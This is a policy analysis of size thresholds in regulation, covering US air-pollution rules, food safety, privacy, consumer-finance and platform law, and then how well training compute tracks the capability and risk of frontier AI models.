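Legislators can also keep a firm in the stricter tier after it falls below the threshold. The United States did this for toxic air pollution from 1995 to 2018. Under the Clean Air Act, a "major source" is a facility that has the potential to emit at least 10 tons a year of any one hazardous air pollutant, such as benzene, or 25 tons of any combination. The 25-ton limit is an aggregation rule, so it covers a factory that emits 9 tons each of three pollutants. Major sources must meet strict standards based on the best-controlled plants in their industry. Smaller facilities, called area sources, face looser requirements.

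Because the Act's definition takes account of pollution controls, complying with the rule can itself bring a plant below the threshold, a problem that hog farms do not have. Suppose a plant would emit 40 tons of benzene a year without controls, and the equipment that the standards require cuts this by 95%, to 2 tons. If the plant then became an area source, its owner could run the equipment less often and let emissions rise to just under 10 tons, almost five times as much.

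EPA's 1995 "once in, always in" guidance prevented this by permanently treating a plant as a major source if it was still one on the first date for complying with a standard. The policy lasted more than twenty years, but later administrations repeatedly changed it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources under the Clean Air Act* and EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2026) record the main steps.

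| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | EPA issues the "once in, always in" guidance |
| January 2007 | EPA proposes to replace it but never finishes the rule |
| January 2018 | EPA withdraws the guidance |
| October 2020 | A new EPA rule lets major sources become area sources at any time, if they limit their emissions |
| September 2024 | EPA restores lasting duties for sources of seven persistent pollutants that build up in living things |
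| June 2025 | President Trump signs a resolution of Congress that cancels the 2024 rule |
| January 2026 | EPA puts the 2020 text back into its regulations |

The cancellation will be hard to reverse because Congress used a law that bars EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule, as WBHM's *Congress moves to loosen toxic air pollution rules* reports. A later Congress could still pass a new statute. States and environmental groups had also challenged the 2020 rule in court, and the case was still undecided in February 2026.

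The main argument against lasting status is that it takes away a reason to cut pollution. In a House debate in the Congressional Record (2025), supporters of the repeal objected that a facility remained a major source even if it invested heavily in reducing its emissions. The objection has some merit, because a plant that emits 11 tons might be able to reach 9 by changing its solvent, but the owner has less reason to pay for the change if the plant's duties will stay the same. EPA estimated that cancelling the 2024 rule would save firms $65.5 million a year.

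The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, makes the opposite case in *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections*. It argues that plants often fell below the limit because of the standards, so emissions could rise again if the standards no longer applied. In its analysis of the 2020 rule, EPA estimated that emissions of hazardous pollutants would rise by 919 to 1,258 tons a year. That estimate can't be compared directly with the $65.5 million, because the 2024 rule restored the stricter duties for only seven pollutants.

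The better policy depends on why plants fall below the limit. If a factory closes half its production lines, it has become a smaller source of pollution, and there is little reason to keep it in the stricter tier. If its emissions fell because of equipment that the standards required, releasing it from the standards removes the requirement that lowered them. Congress could have separated the two cases by defining major sources based on their emissions before controls. The first factory would then leave the stricter tier, while the second would stay in it.

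Another option is to let a plant leave the stricter tier but require it to keep its emissions low. EPA proposed something similar in 2023, which would have let plants become area sources with added safeguards on their emissions. In the benzene example, the plant could drop the other duties of a major source but would still have to keep its emissions near 2 tons. Setting a lower threshold for leaving the tier than for entering it would not ensure this. If plants entered at 10 tons and could leave at 5, the benzene plant could leave at 2 and then let its emissions rise to 9.9 without re-entering the tier.

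Lasting status also gives firms a stronger reason not to cross the threshold. A duty that costs $5,000 a year is a modest expense if the firm can escape it by shrinking next year, but a permanent duty costs about $71,000 in today's money at a discount rate of 7%. An owner who is unsure whether a larger business will last may decide not to expand. Legislators can reduce this effect by ending the status after a fixed number of years below the threshold, though a firm willing to wait can then escape the duty.

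## Writing exceptions for small but risky firms: consumer law

A small firm can put many people at risk even if it isn't staying small to avoid a rule. A company with ten employees can sell personal data about millions of people, and a farm with a single field can sell contaminated lettuce. Several consumer laws keep a size threshold because it is simple, then add a second test to cover such firms. Depending on the law, that test is based on outbreaks of illness, the source of a firm's income, the risk of a particular activity, a regulator's judgement of the firm or the number of people a service reaches.

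### Food safety: an exemption the regulator can withdraw

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables, covering irrigation water, manure and workers' hygiene, and to make food factories plan against hazards. Small producers objected to the fixed costs, and Senators Jon Tester and Kay Hagan won an amendment. It exempts a farm from most of the produce standards if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year over three years, in 2011 dollars, and more than half of those sales go to "qualified end-users". These are consumers anywhere, plus restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles.

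FDA's *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs* gives the limits now in force, which apply to average sales from 2023 to 2025.

| Producer | Average yearly sales must be below | Must most sales be direct or local? |
|---|---|---|
| Farms wholly outside the produce standards | $34,324 of produce | No |
| Farms with the Tester-Hagan exemption | $686,476 of all food | Yes |
| Very small makers of human food, with lighter duties | $1,372,952 of human food | No |

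The limits rise with prices. The exemption's limit for 2018 was $539,982, according to the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, so a farm with steady sales of $600,000 is small enough now but would have been too large then.

The amendment uses direct sales as a proxy for risk. Suppose two farms each sell $600,000 of lettuce a year. One sells $350,000 of it at farmers' markets and to local restaurants, so it is exempt. The other sells only $250,000 that way and the rest to a national distributor, so it must meet the full standards. The lettuce may be equally clean, but the distributor mixes it with other farms' lettuce and ships it across the country, where a bad batch can reach more people before anyone traces it. Yet a sauce company with sales of $1.2 million qualifies for lighter duties even if it sells every jar through distributors, because small food makers don't have to meet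 the direct-sales test.

A test based on customers can also give odd results when the market changes. In May 2020, when the pandemic disrupted supply chains, FDA relaxed the eligibility criteria so that farms that had lost their usual buyers could keep the exemption. The relaxation lasted until November 2023, and FDA expects farms to have the data for normal three-year averages again in 2027.

Another exclusion depends more directly on hazard. According to NC State Extension's *Exemptions Produce Safety Rule*, the standards do not apply to crops that people rarely eat raw, such as asparagus and kidney beans. Cooking these crops kills most bacteria, whatever the size of the farm.

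FDA can withdraw a farm's exemption when an active investigation directly links an outbreak to the farm, or when conditions there make withdrawal necessary to protect public health. The agency must first consider other measures, such as a warning letter or a recall, and give the farmer 15 days to respond. After an order, the farm normally has 120 days to comply, which is longer than lettuce takes to grow, so withdrawal serves to change how the farm works in later seasons. To stop a dangerous batch, FDA must use its general powers over contaminated food, which also cover exempt farms.

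#### Do pathogens depend on farm size?

Large produce growers fought the amendment in 2010, arguing that bacteria can contaminate food from a farm of any size, so the same standards should apply to everyone. Supporters of small farms answered that the outbreaks behind the law had come from long industrial supply chains. The two sides were partly talking about different components of expected illness, which is the chance that a serving is contaminated multiplied by the number of servings. The growers' point concerns the chance per serving, but the number of people a single bad batch can reach depends on scale.

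Selling food locally can keep an outbreak small, but it does not make the food safe, as two outbreaks in 2011 show. Listeria on cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado made 147 people ill across 28 states, and 33 of them died. The same summer, deer contaminated strawberries on an Oregon farm whose fruit was sold locally at roadside stands and farmers' markets. About 15 people fell ill and at least one died.

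Even if the growers are right about the chance per serving, fixed costs can still justify exempting the smallest farms. To justify a generous limit, though, supporters need the stronger claim that regulation prevents less harm per serving when sales are direct.

Outbreak records cannot settle the matter, because health officials are much more likely to notice a large outbreak. Suppose one serving in 20,000 makes somebody ill. A farm that sells 2 million servings a year sickens 100 people, and investigators will probably find it. A farm that sells 20,000 servings sickens one person. American health authorities count an outbreak only when at least two people fall ill from the same food, so the smaller farm might never cause a recorded outbreak. A hundred such farms do as much harm as the large one, yet hardly any would lose their exemption after an outbreak. FDA appears to have withdrawn very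 few exemptions, if any, but withdrawals would be rare whether small farms are safe or their victims go uncounted.

### California's privacy law: alternative triggers

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see the personal data a business holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. It applies to a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets any one of three tests:

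- Its yearly revenue exceeds $26.625 million, a figure the state adjusted for inflation in 2025 from the original $25 million.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

"Sharing" here means passing data on for advertising that follows people from one company's site to another's.

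If revenue were the only test, the law would not cover a data broker with 12 employees and $2 million in revenue that sells profiles of 3 million people. The second test brings it under the law. A still smaller broker might sell detailed profiles of only 20,000 people, but if those sales bring in 80% of its income, the third test applies. The law covers both companies without a regulator having to identify them first.

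All three tests ignore how sensitive the data is. A health app with 90,000 users and $5 million in subscriptions could earn another $500,000 by selling users' medical diaries and still fall outside the law. The third test also depends on income unrelated to privacy. If a broker with $1 million in data sales merges with a café chain with $1.5 million in revenue, data sales fall to 40% of the total, even though the broker sells the same data as before. The law would then not cover the merged company unless it deals in the data of 100,000 people. Avoiding the law by splitting a business is harder, because the law also covers an affiliate under common control if it uses the same brand and receives the business's consumer data.

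The second test originally set the threshold at 50,000 consumers, households or devices, and it counted data that a business merely received for commercial purposes. A website that logged 137 new devices a day would reach 50,000 in a year, so the test could have covered many ordinary shops. In 2020 voters approved an initiative that raised the threshold to 100,000 consumers or households and stopped counting devices and data that a business merely received.

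This trigger also made the law's reach hard to predict. A 2019 economic assessment for California's attorney general estimated that the Act would cover between about 16,000 and 570,000 businesses. Officials could estimate how many companies had more than $25 million in revenue, but nobody had counted how many smaller ones handled enough data to be covered. The first public penalty, $1.2 million in 2022, was against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which is far too large for the case to show whether the other triggers work against small firms.

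### GDPR records: an exception that left few firms exempt

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep a written record of what personal data they process, why, and with whom they share it. Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 staff, but the exemption does not cover processing that is likely to create a risk to people's rights, is "not occasional", or involves criminal records or sensitive data, such as health or religion.

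The second condition undid most of the exemption. A bakery with five employees pays them every month, so it processes staff data regularly. Working Party 29's *Position Paper on the derogations from the obligation to maintain records*, which explained how the national data regulators read the article, confirmed that any one of the conditions is enough to require a record and that routine processing of staff data is not occasional. The bakery therefore has to keep a record of its payroll. It may leave out occasional, harmless processing, such as the guest list for an anniversary party, so the exemption usually only shortens the record.

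This has the same structure as California's list of alternative triggers, and the same weakness. Each trigger adds firms to those already covered, so the broadest one limits how much of the exemption can remain. If 98% of small firms process some data regularly, at most 2% can be wholly exempt, whatever the other conditions are. Regularity was also a poor guide to risk. Running a monthly payroll is regular but mostly harmless, while a riskier act, such as copying a million customers' location histories to a new partner, may happen only once.

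#### The proposal for 750 staff

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 staff and replacing the three conditions with one. A firm would have to keep records only for processing likely to result in a *high* risk, the same test that already decides when it must carry out a full impact assessment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, broadly supported the proposal. In their press release, *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025), the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, conceded that the existing exemption "did not always achieve its goal".

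*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025) suggests that removing the old conditions may matter more in practice than raising the staff limit. The number of companies each change would affect supports this. The higher limit would bring in about 38,000 more companies, according to the National Law Review, whereas small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of all companies in the EU. Most of those firms were already under the old limit but benefited little from it.

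The regulators also asked why the Commission had chosen 750 when it had first told them 500. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then agreed to set the limit at 1,000 staff, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). That number comes from a new EU-wide category of "small mid-cap" companies, which are up to four times the size of a medium-sized firm. Lawmakers created the category to help growing businesses, and the number has no particular connection with data protection.

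The negotiators strengthened the risk test. Under the agreed text, a firm must always keep records of a core activity that obliges it to appoint a data protection officer. These activities are regular, large-scale monitoring of people and large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records. A company with 20 staff that tracks millions of phones must therefore keep records of the tracking but not of its payroll processing.

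The exemption is still based only on staff numbers, against the regulators' advice, although the small mid-cap category also has financial limits. A software company with 300 staff and €1 billion in revenue could therefore stop recording its low-risk processing. The risk is limited because the company would still have to record any dangerous processing. If the risk test is good, the size limit determines only who must record harmless processing, such as payroll, which a factory with 1,100 staff will have to record and one with 900 will not.

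A more serious difficulty is that each firm has to judge its own risk. The EDPB and EDPS note that a firm must assess its processing before it can rely on the exemption, and Working Party 29 had described the record as useful for that assessment. A firm that stops keeping the record may therefore overlook risky processing that requires it to keep one.

The European Parliament approved the change in late November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii* (2026) reported that the package's four bills each received between 572 and 627 votes in favour. The Council still had to adopt the change formally, European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) noted on 27 November, so the old limit of 250 and its three conditions remained in force. Within five years of the new rules taking effect, the Commission must report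 on how they work.

### Consumer finance: designation by the regulator

After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 and let it supervise banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Supervision lets the bureau demand records and send examiners without first proving a violation. Consumer finance law also applies to smaller banks, but their usual regulators examine them.

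Assets would be a bad measure of risk for nonbanks, companies that lend, collect debts or move money without a banking licence. A debt collector needs little more than telephones and a list of debtors, so one with $2 million in assets can harass a million people. Congress therefore gave the CFPB authority over all mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders, and over the larger firms in other markets that the bureau defines by rule. The bureau can also designate any other nonbank for supervision, whatever its size, if it has "reasonable cause" to find that the company's conduct poses risks to consumers. It must give the company notice and a chance to respond before issuing an order, as insideARM's *CFPB Proposes Stricter Standards Limiting Supervision of Nonbanks* explains.

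The CFPB wrote procedures for using this power in 2013 but made no public use of them before announcing in 2022 that it would revive the "dormant authority", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Updates Risk Based Nonbank Supervision Designation Process* (2024). Some companies have accepted supervision confidentially. Only a few contested designations are public, and Mondaq's *CFPB Updates Procedures for Determining Nonbank Supervision* names two: World Acceptance, a large instalment lender, in 2023, and Google Payment in 2024. Although the power is suited to small, risky firms, the public cases mainly involve large ones. The confidential cases may be different.

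Under new leadership in 2025, the bureau withdrew the Google order and another against an instalment lender. In August, it proposed to designate a company only when there is a high likelihood of significant harm. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Proposes Limiting Its Nonbank Lender Supervision*, the bureau argued that case-by-case decisions had produced inconsistent standards, left companies uncertain and risked departing from what Congress intended. In a final rule that September, the CFPB (2025) rescinded most of the procedures it had added since 2022.

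The complaint about uncertainty is fair, since a company cannot look up whether its conduct "poses risks". But the proposed test could exclude serious cases. Suppose one payment company has a 10% chance of losing $200 million of its customers' money, an expected loss of $20 million. Another is 90% likely to overcharge a million customers by $5 each, an expected loss of $4.5 million. The bureau might designate neither, because the likelihood is low in the first case and the harm to each person is small in the second. The bureau also asked for comments on restricting the test further, so that only potential violations of law would count as risks. A stricter test would require the bureau to know more about a company before sending examiners.

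Cooley's *CFPB Rescinds Amendments to Confidentiality of Nonbank Supervisory Proceeding Outcomes* expected the proposal to reduce the number of nonbanks under supervision. By early September 2026, House Republicans had introduced a bill to change the bureau's supervision powers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026). The bureau went from reviving the power to restricting it within three years, although Congress had not changed the words "reasonable cause," so the protection a designation power gives depends heavily on who runs the agency.

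### Online platforms: reach in place of staff

Staff numbers are an especially bad guide to the influence of an online service. WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million monthly users when Facebook bought it in 2014. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets from many of its duties for online platforms, such as running a complaints system. But the exemption ends at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Even a tiny company with that many users has all the ordinary duties of a platform, plus the strictest tier, which requires yearly assessments of the risks it poses to society, measures to reduce them and independent audits.

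Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months. The European Commission then designates the very large ones, and the strictest duties begin four months later. Unlike the CFPB, the Commission does not need to make a finding about a company's conduct. It named the first 19 services in April 2023, among them Wikipedia, whose non-profit publisher might have fallen below a revenue threshold. Most of the others belonged to very large companies, so the override of the small-firm exemption has had little effect so far.

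The main disputes have been about how to count users. The fashion retailer Zalando reported 83 million users but argued that only those who viewed other sellers' goods should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell which users had seen those goods. In early 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users, just below the threshold. A regulator has good reason to check a number that close, though it may be accurate.

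Reach measures how many people a service could harm, but not how dangerous it is to each of them. A forum that recruits 2 million users to violent extremism stays in the ordinary tier. A service's status also changes with its popularity. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, because its audience had stayed below 45 million for a year, though the site was no safer for a child who found it. Stripchat still had duties to protect children, but national authorities became responsible for enforcing them.

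### Choosing between the devices

The five laws differ in who has to notice that a small firm is risky, and when.

| Device | Can a firm tell whether stricter duties apply? | What must the regulator do? | When do stricter duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawable exemption (US food safety) | Yes, until it receives an order | Trace an outbreak or find bad conditions, then justify an order | Usually after people fall ill |
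| Alternative triggers (California privacy) | Yes, if it counts the data it trades | Set the numbers and check firms afterwards | When the firm meets any test |
| Risk exception (GDPR records) | Only by judging its own risk | Publish guidance and review firms' judgements | Before harm, if the firm judges correctly |
| Designation (US consumer finance) | No | Find the firm, gather evidence and hear its reply | After an order |
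| Reach (EU platforms) | Yes, apart from disputes over counting | Check user numbers and designate | Four months after designation |

Alternative triggers apply earliest and give firms the most certainty, but they also cover harmless firms. Designation can spare those firms but takes longer. Suppose ten small firms would each cause $500,000 of harm a year for five years, and a rule that costs each firm $100,000 a year would prevent all of it. Over the five years, a trigger that covers eight of the ten from the start would yield a net benefit of $16 million, minus $500,000 for each harmless firm it also covers.

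Suppose instead that the regulator designates all ten dangerous firms but needs two years and $100,000 to build each case. That leaves three years of protection and a net benefit of $11 million. The trigger is better if it wrongly covers fewer than ten harmless firms. If the regulator finds only five of the dangerous firms, the net benefit of designation falls to $5.5 million, and the trigger is better if it wrongly covers no more than 21 harmless firms. A regulator with a small staff should therefore accept a trigger that wrongly covers more harmless firms.

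The kind of harm can matter more than any of these numbers. If each dangerous firm causes a single disaster in its first year, designating firms after two years prevents nothing, and neither does withdrawing an exemption after the disaster. Waiting for evidence is more reasonable for harms that start small and that somebody will report, such as unlawful fees. The GDPR's risk exception can work before any harm occurs, but it suits firms able and willing to recognise their own risks, and the firm that most needs a rule may judge itself safe.

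Legislators can write triggers for known warning signs, such as income from selling data, and also let a regulator designate firms whose danger nobody foresaw. The triggers keep working when the agency is short of staff or its leaders lose interest. Consumer finance lacked that protection for many small nonbanks, which the regulator could reach only by designation. The EU's AI Act does something similar to this combination for AI models, with a compute threshold and a power to designate models below it.

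## How well training compute tracks dangerous AI capability

Legislators who regulate frontier developers want to prevent catastrophes, which their statutes define as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The relevant risk is therefore the severe harm a model could cause or help someone cause. It depends on what the model can do, the safeguards that limit its use, and who can use it. A model that can break into a power company's network is less dangerous if only twenty vetted engineers have access to it than if anyone can download it.

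Risk also depends on circumstances outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions cope with attacks. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so the harm depends partly on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. Training compute is directly related only to what the model can do. How well it sorts models by risk depends on how closely it tracks that ability and how often the other factors change which models are most dangerous.

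### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators could have based their thresholds on tests of dangerous abilities or on the number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, compares possible measures by when they become known, how hard they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them. Compute is known earlier than test results or user numbers. A developer learns a model's test results only after training it and its number of users only after release, so neither can trigger a duty about how the developer trains the model or protects it from theft during training.

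Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a score on a particular test. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model, which is usually less risky. A hog farmer who stops at 2,499 animals likewise produces less manure. With a test score, the developer might lower it without making the model much less capable.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that large training runs are easy to detect because they need a lot of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. In principle, then, regulators could check developers' compute use from outside. But Ansari also found that the EU and the United States had relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

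### The 2023 executive order

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company developing a model above it had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

The order's threshold was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no company had officially reported a model that large as of July 2024. They see a reason to set a threshold above all existing models, since the next generation may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen. However, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act explained why its threshold wasn't higher or lower.

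President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any publicly known model had crossed its main threshold of 10^26. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois still went on to use the same number.

### Compute and measured ability

The best recent measurement of the link between compute and ability covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the models' compute with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. If y is a model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute, their equation is

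ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log c + period + developer + model.

The last three terms stand for the progress all developers shared over time, the particular developer's advantage, and whatever remains for the individual model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency would perform as well as a model at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. If both used the same compute and the less efficient model scored 50%, the other would score about 78%. The more efficient model would need only 2.4 × 10^24 operations to match the less efficient one trained with 10^26, which would put it below both the European and American thresholds.

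Compute matters much more for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period, which ended in September 2023, and 88% in the last. Each percentage applies to a single leading model, so these figures don't show that compute would rank several leading models correctly. They do suggest that a developer needs a great deal of compute to beat every existing model.

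More recent figures show what happens after a developer reaches a new level. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models by combining many tests into one capability score. The table gives the scores of six models whose training compute Epoch AI also estimated.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
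| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

If a regulator wanted to cover every model that scores at least 145, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 and would cover GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which score below 145. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only Grok 4 and miss the other three models that score at least 145. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated training compute.

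Six selected models can't establish an error rate, and these six make compute look like a worse predictor of capability than it is. The strongest models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.5 with a score of 158, are missing because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. OpenAI plausibly used more than 10^26 operations for GPT-5.5, in which case the American threshold classified it correctly. The uncertainty ranges of the four highest scores in the table also overlap, so their exact order means little. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 is much too large to be measurement error. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is only 8 points.

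The capability score also measures general ability. A regulator would need the same comparison for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, with a compute estimate for every model.

### Better algorithms

Kimi K2.5 could do more than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute, partly because developers had found better ways to train models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training efficiency improves 2 to 6 times a year, so reaching the same ability takes between a half and a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, and another of about 3 times a year for recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate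 of about 6 times a year.

If better algorithms double training efficiency each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in 3.3 years, which equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. If efficiency triples each year, this takes 2.1 years, and if it grows sixfold, about 15 months. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could therefore reproduce it below the European threshold within roughly one to three years, even without cheaper chips.

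Estimated rates of algorithmic progress depend on the method of measurement and the amount of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found slower progress when it pooled all models with known compute than when it compared models within families that share a training method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for tiny models trained with 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. The savings seem to be greatest for large models, the ones legislators want to regulate.

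Better algorithms mainly cause under-inclusion, but they also cause some over-inclusion. GPT-4 is still above the EU's threshold, although many models that anyone can download now outperform it.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI lists distilling other companies' models among the main ways for developers with little compute to catch up. The student model gains much of the teacher's ability, but its compute figure doesn't include the teacher's training compute, so distillation makes compute thresholds under-inclusive.

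Counting more of the compute only partly solves the problem. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student model on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) written by a teacher model that was trained with 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act suggests counting the computation used to generate such synthetic data. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters (adjustable numbers), it performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the data takes 2 × 10^23 operations. This raises the student's total to only 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold.

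Legislators could add all the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This would put the student above both thresholds, but it would also put a small model there if it had learned only email summarisation from the teacher. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's frontier law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

A distilled model is unlikely to be the first with a dangerous ability, since it learns from a model that already has that ability. The danger is that distillation spreads the ability to developers who have no regulatory duties.

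### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

After the main training run, developers improve a model with further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this extra training can improve a model's ability as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would, while usually using about 1% as much compute as the main run.

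At those rates, a model that uses 9 × 10^24 operations in its main run has a total of 9.09 × 10^24 afterwards, still below the European threshold, but it now performs like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations under the old methods. Counting the extra compute therefore does little to prevent under-inclusion unless developers use much more of it. Developers of recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have used far more than 1% extra compute for reinforcement learning, so the total matters more now than it did in 2024.

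Heim and Koessler's answer was to set the threshold with the finished product in mind, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin. They expected similar improvements to reach models of every size, and some to work better on large ones, so the most capable models would still be those with the most compute. That is a good defence if the law covers only the most capable models, but not if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

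Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, causes a different kind of under-inclusion. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers immediately might take only 10^24 if the model can use enough inference compute. Neither the EU's threshold nor the 2023 order counted inference compute.

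Inference compute can raise a model's capability only so far. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times its usual inference compute, because its performance would plateau. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar when it gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

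However, long runs can be cheap. Each run on that task could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weight models. A threshold for inference compute would also be hard to apply, because the total depends on how each user runs the model, and the developer may never know that total.

### Specialised biology models

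Some models predict the structure of proteins or design new ones, and a few of these might help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Protein models need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, so a single threshold of 10^26 operations would miss nearly all of them.

The 2023 order dealt with this by setting a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Like the thresholds for toxic chemicals, this one was weighted by hazard. In the formula T = H/h, it treated an operation spent on biological data as 1,000 times as dangerous as any other. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one model exceeded the biological threshold.

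Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Data quality matters more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and there was little evidence that more compute reliably makes them more capable. Training with 10^23 operations would cost around $70,000 at the prices they assumed, so many university laboratories could also exceed the threshold with harmless models. The lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. A regulator might do better to ask what data a developer used, since a model trained on the genes of dangerous viruses needs more attention than one trained on wheat.

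### Safeguards and access

Two models with the same training compute and abilities can pose very different risks, depending on whether their developers release the weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can then undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

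Safeguards can matter more than a large difference in ability. Suppose a closed model would succeed in 40% of attempted cyberattacks without safeguards, but its safeguards block 99% of attempts. An attacker then has a 0.4% chance of success. An open model that succeeds in only 20% of attempts, with no working safeguards, gives the attacker a chance fifty times as high. A threshold based on compute, or even on ability, might cover only the closed model.

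Tests of GLM-5.2 show that this concern is realistic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, gave models known flaws in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far the models got in exploiting them. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks in a separate test of safeguards, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

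A compute threshold ignores safeguards and access, so it is under-inclusive when a small model's weights are public and over-inclusive when a large model is closely guarded. Legislators should be cautious about exempting large models because of their safeguards. A developer could weaken the safeguards after getting the exemption, much as a factory that leaves the stricter tier for air pollution by cutting its emissions could let them rise again.

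### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these faults. Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only light, provisional duties. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler would not base rules on issues such as copyright or discrimination on compute at all. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

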